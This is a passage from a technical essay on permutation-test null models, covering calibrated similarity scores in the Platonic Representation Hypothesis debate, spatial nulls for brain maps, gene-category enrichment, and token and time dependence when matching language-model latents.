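1. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
3. Repeat this K times, and sort the K null maxima together with the real one.
4. Take the value at the 95% position as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of the 201 values.

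The calibrated score is then

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the real maximum, and it is set to zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which affects how high the maximum can get. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the search comes after the correction. In the simulations with random layers, scores corrected in this way still rose with depth.

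Under exchangeability, unrelated models get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time. If the inputs come in groups, the shuffles must preserve the grouping. For a single pair of layers, calibrated CKA was very close to debiased CKA in simulations, which is reassuring because the two corrections work quite differently. Calibration also works for scores for which nobody has derived a correction, and it accounts for the search over layers.

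Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs as in the original study. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model. Some of the results were:

| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
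| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained significantly similar under both CKA and neighbour overlap, most of them with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. So vision and language models share some global geometry. The calibration mainly weakened the evidence for convergence, the claim that they share more of it as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues describe calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase, which is a little stronger than a correlation of 0.45 suggests. But the 204 pairs involve only 12 different language models, so a correlation of this size could well be noise.

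They conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, since networks with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. The networks seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. After calibration, a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs, and is sensitive to their exact distances, showed no significant alignment for most pairs of models. Similarly, in comparisons between video and language models, neighbour overlap showed a clear trend for the larger video models, but calibrated CKA showed none.

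### Objections to the calibrated result

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They reason that the threshold τ is close to the highest chance value among all pairs of layers, and the pair with the highest chance value need not be the pair that matches best.

Suppose the best-matching layers of a small model and a vision model have a CKA of 0.5, and the highest chance value anywhere in the search is 0.3. The calibrated score is about 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. With a larger model, the best match rises to 0.6, but another layer with many effective dimensions raises the highest chance value to 0.55. The calibrated score falls to about 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, even though the best match improved and its own chance value may not have changed.

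Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

| Family | Raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance value grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

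I̶t would be premature to read this as a rescue of the Platonic hypothesis.

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues predicted in advance that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed to −0.88. The results also depended on the preprocessing used by Huh and colleagues, who clip extreme activation values and scale each activation vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

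The two studies' results for debiased CKA also conflict. The measure's chance value is already zero, so calibration should hardly affect it, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 in the earlier study. The studies measure the trend differently, one within families and the other across all pairs, but that doesn't obviously explain why subtracting a value near zero would change the result so much.

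*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close. To separate these two differences, the paper uses minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links while keeping the total length as small as possible, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally increased with capability. The trend flattened when a shared link counted fully only if its length also agreed, and the same happened with neighbour overlap. On this account, the networks converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances.

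The spanning tree may be less global than it seems. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but this agreement had no established trend with model size.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the neighbour overlap measure. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the closest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. They kept the original queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlaps between two vision models or two language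 models were still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance value, which is below one in a million for a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that the comparison with chance isn't the issue, because identical representations would agree on neighbourhoods of every size. When they let the neighbourhood size k grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They take this to mean that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently, and that the "local" agreement remaining after calibration was actually coarse.

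Shi and colleagues agree that using a fixed k in a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. But the change doesn't affect all pairs of models equally. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images in their test, overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of about ten, while overlap between Pythia models trained from different seeds stayed almost constant.

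Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in newer models. They measured 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and extrapolated the trend line from the models Huh and colleagues used. When capability was measured on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing their average. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models in this test were all versions of DINOv2, so the levelling-off may partly reflect the limits of that family. Koepke and colleagues leave the effect of improving both kinds of model together to future work.

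## Spatially constrained nulls for brain maps

Shuffling the inputs gives a valid null only if the inputs are exchangeable. Neuroscientists found a clear violation of this condition when they began to compare brain maps. A brain map assigns a number to each place on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The number may be the cortex's thickness, its content of myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres) or the activity of a gene. The places are either a few hundred regions from an atlas or tens of thousands of points, called vertices, on a digital model of the surface. To test whether two maps are related, researchers usually correlate them across places.

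Nearby places in a brain map tend to have similar values, which neuroscientists call spatial autocorrelation. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, attribute it partly to biology, such as gradual changes in gene activity across the cortex, and partly to the smoothing that most imaging analyses apply. It typically extends over tens of millimetres, so real maps have broad areas of high and low values. Shuffling the places breaks up these areas and leaves noise. Two unrelated noise maps hardly ever correlate strongly over 400 regions, but two unrelated smooth maps often do, because dozens of regions agree at once if a high area in one map happens to overlap a high area in the other.

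Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, measured how often this happens. They generated random maps as smooth as a real myelin-related map and correlated them in pairs across almost 30,000 vertices. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for 91% of these pairs under the ordinary test.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent places that would carry as much information as the dependent places at hand. There is a simple formula for n places in a row. Suppose that neighbouring values correlate at a in the first map and at b in the second, and that places k steps apart correlate at aᵏ and bᵏ. If the maps are unrelated, the correlation r between them averages zero, and its variance in a long row is about

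var(r) ≈ (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …) / n = (1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

With independent places, only the 1 in the first bracket would remain. The other terms come from pairs of places one, two, three or more steps apart, which push r in the same direction when both maps are smooth. Since n independent places give a variance of about 1/n, the effective sample size is

n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

For 400 regions with a = b = 0.9, the effective sample size is 400 × 0.19/1.81, or about 42. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from about 0.10 to about 0.30. Someone who used the threshold for 400 independent regions would find a significant correlation in roughly half of all pairs of unrelated maps.

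Only the product ab matters, so the problem disappears if either map is pure noise. A finer atlas doesn't help. Halving the distance between regions gives 800 of them, but it also raises the correlation between neighbours from 0.9 to about 0.95, so the effective sample size is still 42. The naive threshold drops to 0.07, which makes false positives more common. Burt and colleagues also found, on simulated two-dimensional grids, that increasing the resolution made a correlation of fixed size more significant by the ordinary test, but not by a test that allowed for smoothness.

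Real brain maps may contain even less information than the example suggests. *Null map performance*, a benchmark run in July 2026 by the developers of the brain-mapping toolbox NiSpace, estimates about 10 effective degrees of freedom for maps of realistic smoothness, whether the atlas has 70 regions or 400.

### Making surrogate maps

The formula assumes that correlation falls off with distance in one simple way. Koussis and colleagues note that the smoothness of real maps often depends on direction and differs between scales. Researchers therefore generate surrogate maps that are about as smooth as the real map but have their peaks in random places. They correlate each surrogate of map A with the real map B and compute the p-value as they would for shuffled data. The main methods differ in how they move the peaks.

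The most widely used method is the spin test, which Alexander-Bloch and colleagues described in 2018. It projects the folded surface of the cortex onto a sphere, rotates the sphere at random, and projects the map's values back. The values keep their arrangement relative to each other but end up over different parts of the brain.

A ring of eight places shows why this matters. Map A has the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 around the ring, and map B has the same hill one place further along. They correlate at 0.67. Three of the eight possible rotations of A correlate with B at least this strongly, so p = 3/8. If we shuffle A's values freely, only about 5% of the arrangements reach 0.67. Free shuffling makes the match look rare because most of the shuffled maps have no hill.

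Rotating a brain map on the sphere preserves its values and the distances between them. If the map is divided into atlas regions, however, the rotated regions don't line up with the original ones. *Spatial null models*, documentation that accompanies a benchmark by Markello and Misic, describes several solutions. One gives each region the value of the nearest rotated region, so some values may appear twice and others not at all. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is also used to pair latents one to one, to give every region a different value while minimizing the total displacement.

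**Matching the variogram.** Burt and colleagues start from a free shuffle and put the smoothness back. They measure smoothness with the variogram γ(h), which is half the average squared difference between places a distance h apart. For the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a row, it is 0.5 at distance 1, 2 at distance 2 and 4.5 at distance 3. For pure noise it is flat. The procedure is:

1. Shuffle the values of the map over all places.
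2. Replace each value with a weighted average over its k nearest neighbours, with weights that fall off exponentially with distance.
3. Find the numbers α and β for which βγ(h) + α, computed from the smoothed map, comes closest to the variogram of the real map.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of k, and keep the best fit.
5. Multiply the smoothed map by √|β| and add independent noise with variance |α|.

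The last step works because multiplying a map by √β multiplies its variogram by β, and adding noise raises the variogram by the same amount at every distance. The fit uses only the closest quarter of all distances, since spatial autocorrelation is mainly local. The surrogates preserve how quickly values diverge over short distances. They don't contain the original values, but one can replace each surrogate value with the original value of the same rank. The method assumes that the values are normally distributed and that the map is equally smooth everywhere.

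**Flipping spatial patterns.** Moran spectral randomisation came to neuroimaging from ecology. It takes its name from Moran's I, a common measure of spatial autocorrelation:

I = Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here zᵢ is the standardised value at place i. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when places i and j are closer together, and is usually the inverse of the distance between them. The eigenvectors of the centred weight matrix are spatial patterns, ordered from smooth to rough, and any map is a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. In a common version of the method, one flips the sign of each coefficient at random and adds the patterns up again. Moran's I depends only on the squares of the coefficients, so it stays the same.

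Moran spectral randomisation needs only a table of distances, not a surface or a sphere. In a typical example of current practice, *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* (2026) uses the spin test for the cortex and Moran spectral randomisation for the cerebellum and subcortical structures, which have no spherical representation.

**Rotating eigenmodes.** The method of Koussis and colleagues also breaks a map into patterns, but derives them from the shape of the cortical surface. These patterns, called geometric eigenmodes, resemble the standing waves on a drum and range from broad to fine. On a sphere, they come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on, and all the modes in a group have the same wavelength. On the folded cortex, the wavelengths within a group are only similar, so the method rescales the modes to make them equivalent. It then applies a random rotation to each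 group, which replaces its modes with mixtures of each other. Finally, it undoes the rescaling and rebuilds the map with its original coefficients.

The surrogate has about as much variation at each wavelength as the real map, but its peaks and troughs are in different places. Koussis and colleagues compare this to a standard method for time series, which keeps the strength of each frequency and randomises its phase. The surrogate also changes the shapes in the map, which they see as an advantage over the spin test, since spinning moves complicated shapes without changing them. This is an advantage if the null hypothesis concerns smoothness alone, but keeping a shape intact seems reasonable when testing whether that particular shape lies in a particular place.

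### What survives a spatial null

Burt and colleagues revisited their own result on gene activity. Over 180 regions, the main pattern of variation across genes correlates at −0.43 with distance from the primary visual cortex. The ordinary p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Against smooth surrogate maps it is 0.25, about what nine independent regions would give. The correlation may therefore arise only because both maps are smooth.

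Other findings held up. The myelin-related map has higher values in sensory regions than in association regions, which combine information from several senses, and the p-value for this difference rose only from below 0.0001 to 0.01. The main pattern of gene activity also accounted for far more of the variation between genes than it would in surrogate maps.

In these comparisons, smoothness widens the null distribution and leaves its average near zero. In other cases it can also shift the average. In *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes*, Bazinet, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested whether connected brain regions have similar properties, such as thickness or myelin content. The correlation between connected regions was always positive, but nearby regions are more likely both to be connected and to be similar, so the surrogates had positive correlations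 too. In the human network of physical connections, none of the five properties had a correlation significantly higher than in the surrogates. When only the longest 20% of connections remained, four of the five were significantly less similar between connected regions than in the surrogates, which a test against zero would have missed.

### False-positive rates

In 2021, Markello and Misic compared ten null models, two naive models that ignored space and eight spatial models that accounted for it. They simulated pairs of maps with a chosen smoothness and correlation, so they knew which pairs were unrelated (*Simulated data analyses*). The naive models consistently gave too many false positives. The spatial models did better, but their false positive rates were still too high and varied between analyses. The atlas and its resolution made little difference.

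Koussis and colleagues report that, in very smooth maps, both the spin test and variogram matching produce false positives at 2 to 10 times the expected rate. For a test at the 5% level, that would be 10% to 50%. They report that their own method stays close to the expected rate over a wide range of smoothness. Bazinet, Liu and Misic, who examined the spin test later in 2025, conclude more cautiously that none of the available methods controls false positives perfectly.

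The NiSpace benchmark follows the design of Markello and Misic, with 500 pairs of unrelated maps for each setting. The naive shuffle had a false positive rate of 60% to 70% at realistic levels of smoothness. With Moran spectral randomisation, the toolbox's default, the rate was within or close to the 3% to 7% range expected from sampling error around 5%.

Every method gave too many false positives on extremely smooth maps. For Moran spectral randomisation, the NiSpace developers say this happens because nearly all of the variation in such a map lies in two or three patterns. Three patterns allow only eight combinations of signs, so the null contains about eight substantially different maps, however many surrogates one generates. The spatial nulls also gave too many false positives on pure noise, where the ordinary shuffle is valid.

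The benchmark identifies one collection of gene maps as smooth enough to require care. Wagstyl, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex*, built it by interpolating and smoothing measurements from 1,304 tissue samples to cover about 30,000 vertices. They used the spin test to check the maps against brain scans. For example, the map for a myelin protein gene correlated significantly with an imaging measure of myelin. The p-values for these checks were all below 0.01 and may be somewhat too small. But Wagstyl and colleagues chose the comparisons because known biology predicted a match, so it is less likely that all the matches arose by chance.

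### Holes, folds and uneven smoothness

The medial wall causes some of the spin test's problems. It is an area on the inner face of each hemisphere where the surface model has no cortex and the map has no data. A rotation moves this hole onto the cortex, and there is no obviously right way to fill it. Some versions of the test use the value of the nearest region. Others drop any region that the hole covers completely, so the number of regions varies between surrogates. Versions that give every region a different value ignore the hole, which can force values to move further than the rotation would take them. Rotating eigenmodes avoids the problem because the modes can be computed on a surface that excludes the medial wall.

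A second source of error is the projection onto the sphere. The cortex and a sphere have different curvature, so no projection can preserve all distances. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, isolated this effect by simulating maps both directly on a sphere and on the folded cortex. The spin test's false-positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness for maps generated on the sphere, but rose with smoothness for maps generated on the cortex. The rate was highest for maps whose Moran's I differed most from that of their rotated versions.

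They also tried removing the rotations that distorted distances most. In their simulations, removing about 78% of the rotations lowered the false-positive rate to 5%. Removing more pushed it below 5%, possibly because the remaining surrogates were too similar to the original map, which makes real relationships harder to detect. The right cut-off may differ for other data, and choosing it by hand gives the researcher another way to influence the result.

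Uneven smoothness is harder to fix. Spatial null models generally assume that a map is equally smooth all over the cortex, which Bazinet and colleagues consider unlikely. If a map changes slowly at the back of the brain and quickly at the front, variogram matching gives its surrogates an intermediate smoothness everywhere, so they are too rough at the back and too smooth at the front. A rotation may move the slow part to the front, where the other map changes quickly. In both cases the surrogates no longer reproduce how much the two real maps could agree by chance, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

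Despite these problems, spatial nulls are much better than shuffling. The brain-map toolbox *neuromaps* includes nine of them and enables them by default.

### Random maps and random genes

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* that popular tests for brain maps don't all define a match in the same way. The spin test and variogram matching typically compare maps averaged over a group of people. SPICE instead correlates two maps from each person, averages the correlations over people, and compares that average with the averages obtained when maps are paired randomly across people.

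Suppose the cortex is thinner deep in its folds, in exactly the same way in everyone. The average maps of thickness and fold depth would correlate strongly and could easily pass the spin test. SPICE would not detect this relationship, because one person's thickness map would match another person's folds just as well as their own. Wang and colleagues propose a statistical model that separates the pattern people share from the differences between them, so that one can test both.

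The choice of null has especially large effects in gene-category enrichment, which researchers use to find which kinds of genes are related to a brain map. Public atlases record the activity of thousands of genes across the brain, and databases assign genes to categories such as "learning" or "aerobic respiration". Researchers correlate each gene's activity map with the brain map, average the correlations within each category, and test which categories score higher than chance.

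One can define chance by keeping the brain map and replacing the gene category with random genes, or by keeping the category and replacing the map with random or spun maps. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* (Cao, Zhan et al., 2024) follows established usage in calling the first a competitive null, which compares the category with other genes, and the second a self-contained null, which considers the category by itself.

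Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, tested the usual method, which compares each gene category with random genes, on 10,000 brain maps made of random numbers. As a reference, they scrambled each gene's map independently, and the average category was significant for only 0.002% of the brain maps after correction for multiple testing. With the real gene maps, the average rose to 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, and the worst categories were significant for about a quarter of the brain maps. When the random brain maps were smooth, the averages rose to 2.8% and 2.2%, and the worst categories were significant for more than 35% of the maps.

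The main cause is that genes in the same category often have similar maps. If one correlates with a random brain map by chance, many of the others will too. For m genes whose maps correlate with each other at c on average, the standard deviation of the category's mean score is √(1 + (m − 1)c) times what it would be for unrelated genes. In humans, c reaches 0.29 for a category of genes involved in producing ATP, the cell's energy carrier. A category of 50 genes with this value would have a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. Random sets of genes lack most of this similarity, so their null distribution is too narrow.

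These errors are hard to spot because they look sensible. Genes in categories related to neurons and metabolism have some of the most similar maps, and these are categories one would expect to find in a study of the brain. Fulcher and colleagues surveyed 76 published analyses and found that categories with higher false-positive rates were also reported more often. One would expect this pattern if many of the reported findings were wrong, though it doesn't show that any particular finding is.

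For real brain maps, the null can decide the result. Fulcher and colleagues examined 14 maps of connections and cell types. Nine had significant categories when compared with random genes, one when compared with random maps, and none when compared with smooth random maps. One of the nine was the density of oligodendrocytes, the cells that produce myelin, in the mouse cortex. Its p-values for aerobic respiration, before correction for multiple testing, were:

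| Null model | Question | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random genes | Do these genes match the map better than other genes do? | 0.0000005 |
| Random maps | Do these genes match the map better than they match noise? | 0.01 |
| Smooth random maps | Do these genes match the map better than they match other smooth maps? | 0.06 |

For the density of inhibitory neurons, however, random genes were the stricter null, with 149 categories significant against random maps and only 8 against random genes. This map follows a gradient across the cortex that many genes share. Almost any set of genes will therefore match this map better than it matches random maps, but few sets will match it better than other genes do.

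Cao and colleagues tested both kinds of null with 1,000 random brain maps, 500 random gene sets and eight ways of summarising the correlations within a set. With random genes as the null, similarity within a set inflated false positives for summaries that keep the sign of each correlation, such as the mean. Summaries that ignore the sign, such as the mean absolute correlation, were less affected. With spun maps as the null, the mean absolute correlation was the unreliable summary, and 13 of the random maps were significantly related to all 500 gene sets.

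In those maps, many genes had strong positive correlations and many others strong negative ones, so any set of genes had a high mean absolute correlation. Cao and colleagues treat the results as false positives, which they are if taken as evidence about a particular gene set. But about 50 of 1,000 random maps should pass a test at the 5% level for each gene set, so 13 maps that pass for every set don't by themselves show that the test is miscalibrated. Comparison with spun maps tests whether the brain map is related to these genes at all, and the result can be the same for every set.

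Cao and colleagues recommend summarizing with the mean when testing against spun maps, and with a sign-insensitive statistic when testing against random genes. They also suggest drawing random genes whose maps are as similar to each other as the maps of the category's genes are. This removes the main flaw of the usual method and still compares the category with other genes. Supporting the claim that a brain map is related to genes for respiration *in particular* requires both this comparison and the one with smooth random maps.

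## Dependence between tokens and between time points

To compare language models, researchers usually run both on a collection of documents and record the activations at every token, which gives a matrix with one row per token. Tokens from the same document are dependent, as nearby points on the cortex are in brain maps. They share a topic, a language and a format, so a latent that fires on one of them is more likely to fire on the others. Activations also depend on a token's position, since documents of the same kind tend to open and close in similar ways. Shuffling the rows freely treats all tokens as exchangeable and breaks up these patterns, so the null scores vary too little.

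### 30,000 tokens from 100 documents

Suppose we compare latents on 100 documents of 300 tokens each. Latent A fires more in some documents than in others, so its values on two tokens from the same document correlate at 0.3. The same is true of latent B in the other network, but the two latents are unrelated. With n tokens in total, m tokens per document, and within-document correlations a and b, the correlation r between the latents averages zero and has a variance of about

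var(r) ≈ (1 + (m − 1)ab) / n

If tokens were independent, the formula would reduce to 1. The other term is needed because a document in which both latents happen to be high raises r through all 300 of its tokens. Here 299 × 0.3 × 0.3 is about 27, so the variance is about 28 times what it would be under a free shuffle, and the 30,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,075 independent ones.

| | According to a free token shuffle | Actual |
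|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of chance correlations | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Correlation needed for significance at the 5% level | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Typical best match among 32,768 unrelated latents | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Someone who used the free shuffle would find a significant correlation in 71% of unrelated pairs. (The last row assumes that chance correlations are roughly normal. Sparse latents can produce more extreme ones.)

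Taking more tokens from the same documents barely increases the effective sample size, just as a finer atlas doesn't help with brain maps. With 3,000 tokens per document, the effective sample size is still about 1,107, and false positives rise to about 90%. Ten times as many documents of the original length would give an effective sample size of about 10,700. For latents that are constant throughout each document, as an ideal latent for French text might be, the effective sample size is the number of documents. The best match among 32,768 unrelated latents of this kind would typically have a correlation of about 0.4.

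A match at 0.8 would exceed chance under either null. The dependence matters more for weak matches and for scores averaged over a whole dictionary, where the difference between a baseline of 0.02 and one of 0.13 could account for most of the result.

### False findings from slow drift

Neuroscientists have measured how often such dependence misleads when the samples are trials or time points instead of tokens. The statistician Udny Yule named the problem "nonsense correlation" in 1926. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Guido Meijer reported in 2021 that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The study was satire, but the correlations did appear in the data, because firing rates and prices both drift slowly.

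Harris (2020) simulated the problem in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. Each session had ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates and an unrelated behavioural variable, recorded over 200 trials. The standard test for multiple regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 sessions. Harris argues that a correlation between two time series should mean a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, not across time points within one session. For language models, the natural equivalent of a repeat is a new document.

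Slow drift also cast doubt on the widely accepted finding that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values, which are the rewards an animal expects from each possible action. Many studies had reported this, usually because a neuron's spike count correlated with the estimated value of exactly one action. But action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates change slowly anyway, so the two can correlate by chance.

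In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with slightly under 10% expected by chance. The rate was also 42% for simulated neurons that did encode action values, so it did not distinguish the two populations. In real recordings from unrelated experiments, the analysis classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't lower the error rate.

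Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose testing whether each neuron's activity correlates more strongly with the action values from its own session than with those from other sessions, as a real action-value neuron's should. This test brought the share of random-walk neurons misclassified as action-value neurons back to about 10% and still detected 29% of the true action-value neurons. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, it reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

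Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats. They found action-value signals above chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum, even when they drew the comparison values from other sessions. So the original claim may well be right, although the usual analysis was poor evidence for it.

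They also suggest that comparing sessions may be too strict in experiments like theirs. The better option switched sides at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths, so action values were often correlated between sessions. Documents that follow a template would raise the same issue. If every document is an email that opens with a greeting, two latents for greetings will still correlate after we pair each email with a different one.

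### Shuffles that keep the dependence

The studies above tested neurons, and none compared null models for matching latents, so applying their results to feature matching is an inference. Their false-positive rates don't carry over, but the argument about exchangeability does. Its practical importance would be easy to measure by running network A on one set of documents and network B on a different set of the same lengths, then counting how many matches a free token shuffle finds significant. Every such match would be false, except those between latents that both depend on position.

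Several shuffles keep more of the dependence. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that people commonly describe permutation tests as assumption-free, although every choice of what to permute builds in assumptions about the null hypothesis. For text, the main options are:

| What to randomise in network B | What it keeps | When it fails |
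|---|---|---|
| Order of whole documents | Dependence within documents, and position if all documents have the same length | Documents are related to each other, such as near-duplicates |
| Tokens at the same position in different documents | Average activity at each position | Tokens within a document depend on each other |
| Tokens within each document | Each document's average activity | Nearby tokens are more alike than distant ones |
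| Starting point (circular shift) | Order of the tokens, except at the join | Activity has a trend, or shifts cut across documents |
| Phases of the Fourier transform | Mean, variance and strength of each frequency | Activity has a trend or is very sparse |

As in the search over layers, one applies the same randomisation to all latents in B and then repeats the search for partners.

**Permuting whole documents** is the best default for testing the claim that two latents are related at all. It corresponds to Harris's session permutation, which gave correct error rates in all of the simulations without a real relationship. Session permutation needs at least five sessions, because four have only 24 orderings. Documents are rarely that scarce, but a latent may be active in very few of them. If 1,000 latents in B each fire throughout one of 100 documents and nowhere else, a similar latent in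 A will have about ten perfect matches by chance. Each match would appear overwhelmingly significant under a free token shuffle, because 300 tokens agree. Document permutation gives p = 0.01 for each match before correcting for the search across B's latents, and an unremarkable result after correcting for it.

Harris warns that a common cause can still produce a significant result under session permutation. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline over several days, neural activity will predict behaviour for that reason alone. Similarly, if half of the documents are computer code, any two latents that respond to code will score above the document-permutation baseline. Permuting documents only within each type would show whether the latents share anything more specific.

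Shuffling tokens within documents tests a narrower claim, that two latents tend to fire on the same tokens within a document. Suppose latent A fires on accented letters and latent B on the French word for "the". Both are active only in French documents, so their correlation is well above the level found when documents are permuted. Shuffling the tokens inside each document would leave the correlation nearly unchanged, because it comes from the latents firing in the same documents rather than on the same tokens.

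This null is still too narrow if activity drifts within a document. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested a similar method from an earlier study, permuting spike counts within blocks of trials, and found that it still misclassified unrelated neurons. Shin and colleagues, some of whom had used the method before, also found that it produced more false positives than expected in simulations, though fewer than the standard test.

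**Circular shifts** move B's activations along by some number of tokens and wrap the end around to the beginning. This produced many false positives in Harris's simulations. A drifting signal rarely ends where it began, so wrapping creates a jump that the real data lack, and the jump makes the shifted data predict behaviour worse. A linear shift avoids this jump because it doesn't wrap the data. It compares the middle segment of one series with the simultaneous segment of the other, then with earlier and later segments. If one series is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, a conservative version of this test is guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate below the chosen level. In the simulations, the rate was under 3% when the chosen level was 5%.

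With many documents in a row, a shift can also misalign their boundaries. A shift of 150 tokens pairs each document in B with halves of two documents in A, so chance agreement partly averages out. In the example with 100 documents, random shifts would make the null distribution nearly a fifth too narrow. Shifting by whole documents fixes this, but such shifts are just permutations of the documents, and there are only 99 besides the real order.

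**Phase randomisation**, the time-series counterpart of rotating eigenmodes, keeps the strength of each frequency but shifts the waves at random. Harris found that it gave many false positives, partly because the surrogate series always ends near the value where it began, unlike a drifting signal. Shin and colleagues found the expected false-positive rate of about 5%, probably because they simulated noise that stayed correlated for only about ten trials, while Harris simulated drifts that could last for much of a session.

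SAE latents seem poorly suited to this method. Most of their values are zero, and randomizing the phases would turn isolated bursts into continuous noise with negative values. Shin and colleagues also used a variant that restores the original set of values, which would bring back the zeros but not necessarily the way bursts cluster.

Researchers who study language models have a simpler solution that neuroscientists rarely have, because they choose all of the model's inputs. They can therefore follow Harris's main advice, which is to randomise one of the variables in the experiment itself. Taking one random token from each of 30,000 independently sampled documents would remove the dependence within documents and make the free shuffle valid. This requires more computation and can't show how latents behave over the course of a document.

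### Shuffled train-test splits

Testing a model on held-out data avoids these problems only if the held-out data are independent of the training data. When Harris held out random time points, unrelated neural activity improved predictions of behaviour in 100% of simulations. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials reduced this to 54% for a behavioural variable that switched between two values, and to 92% for one that drifted continuously.

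The same mistake affected research on whether language models process text as the brain does. In these studies, researchers record people's brain responses as they read or listen to text, then use linear regression to predict those responses from a language model's activations on the same text. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT2-XL predicted the responses better than 42 other models, and that models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain responses. They split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training set and the test set.

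In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that contains no information about language. It gives every sentence its own dimension and then blurs the values across neighbouring sentences of the same passage, so only sentences from the same passage resemble each other. On functional MRI data from two experiments in which people read short passages, this baseline predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

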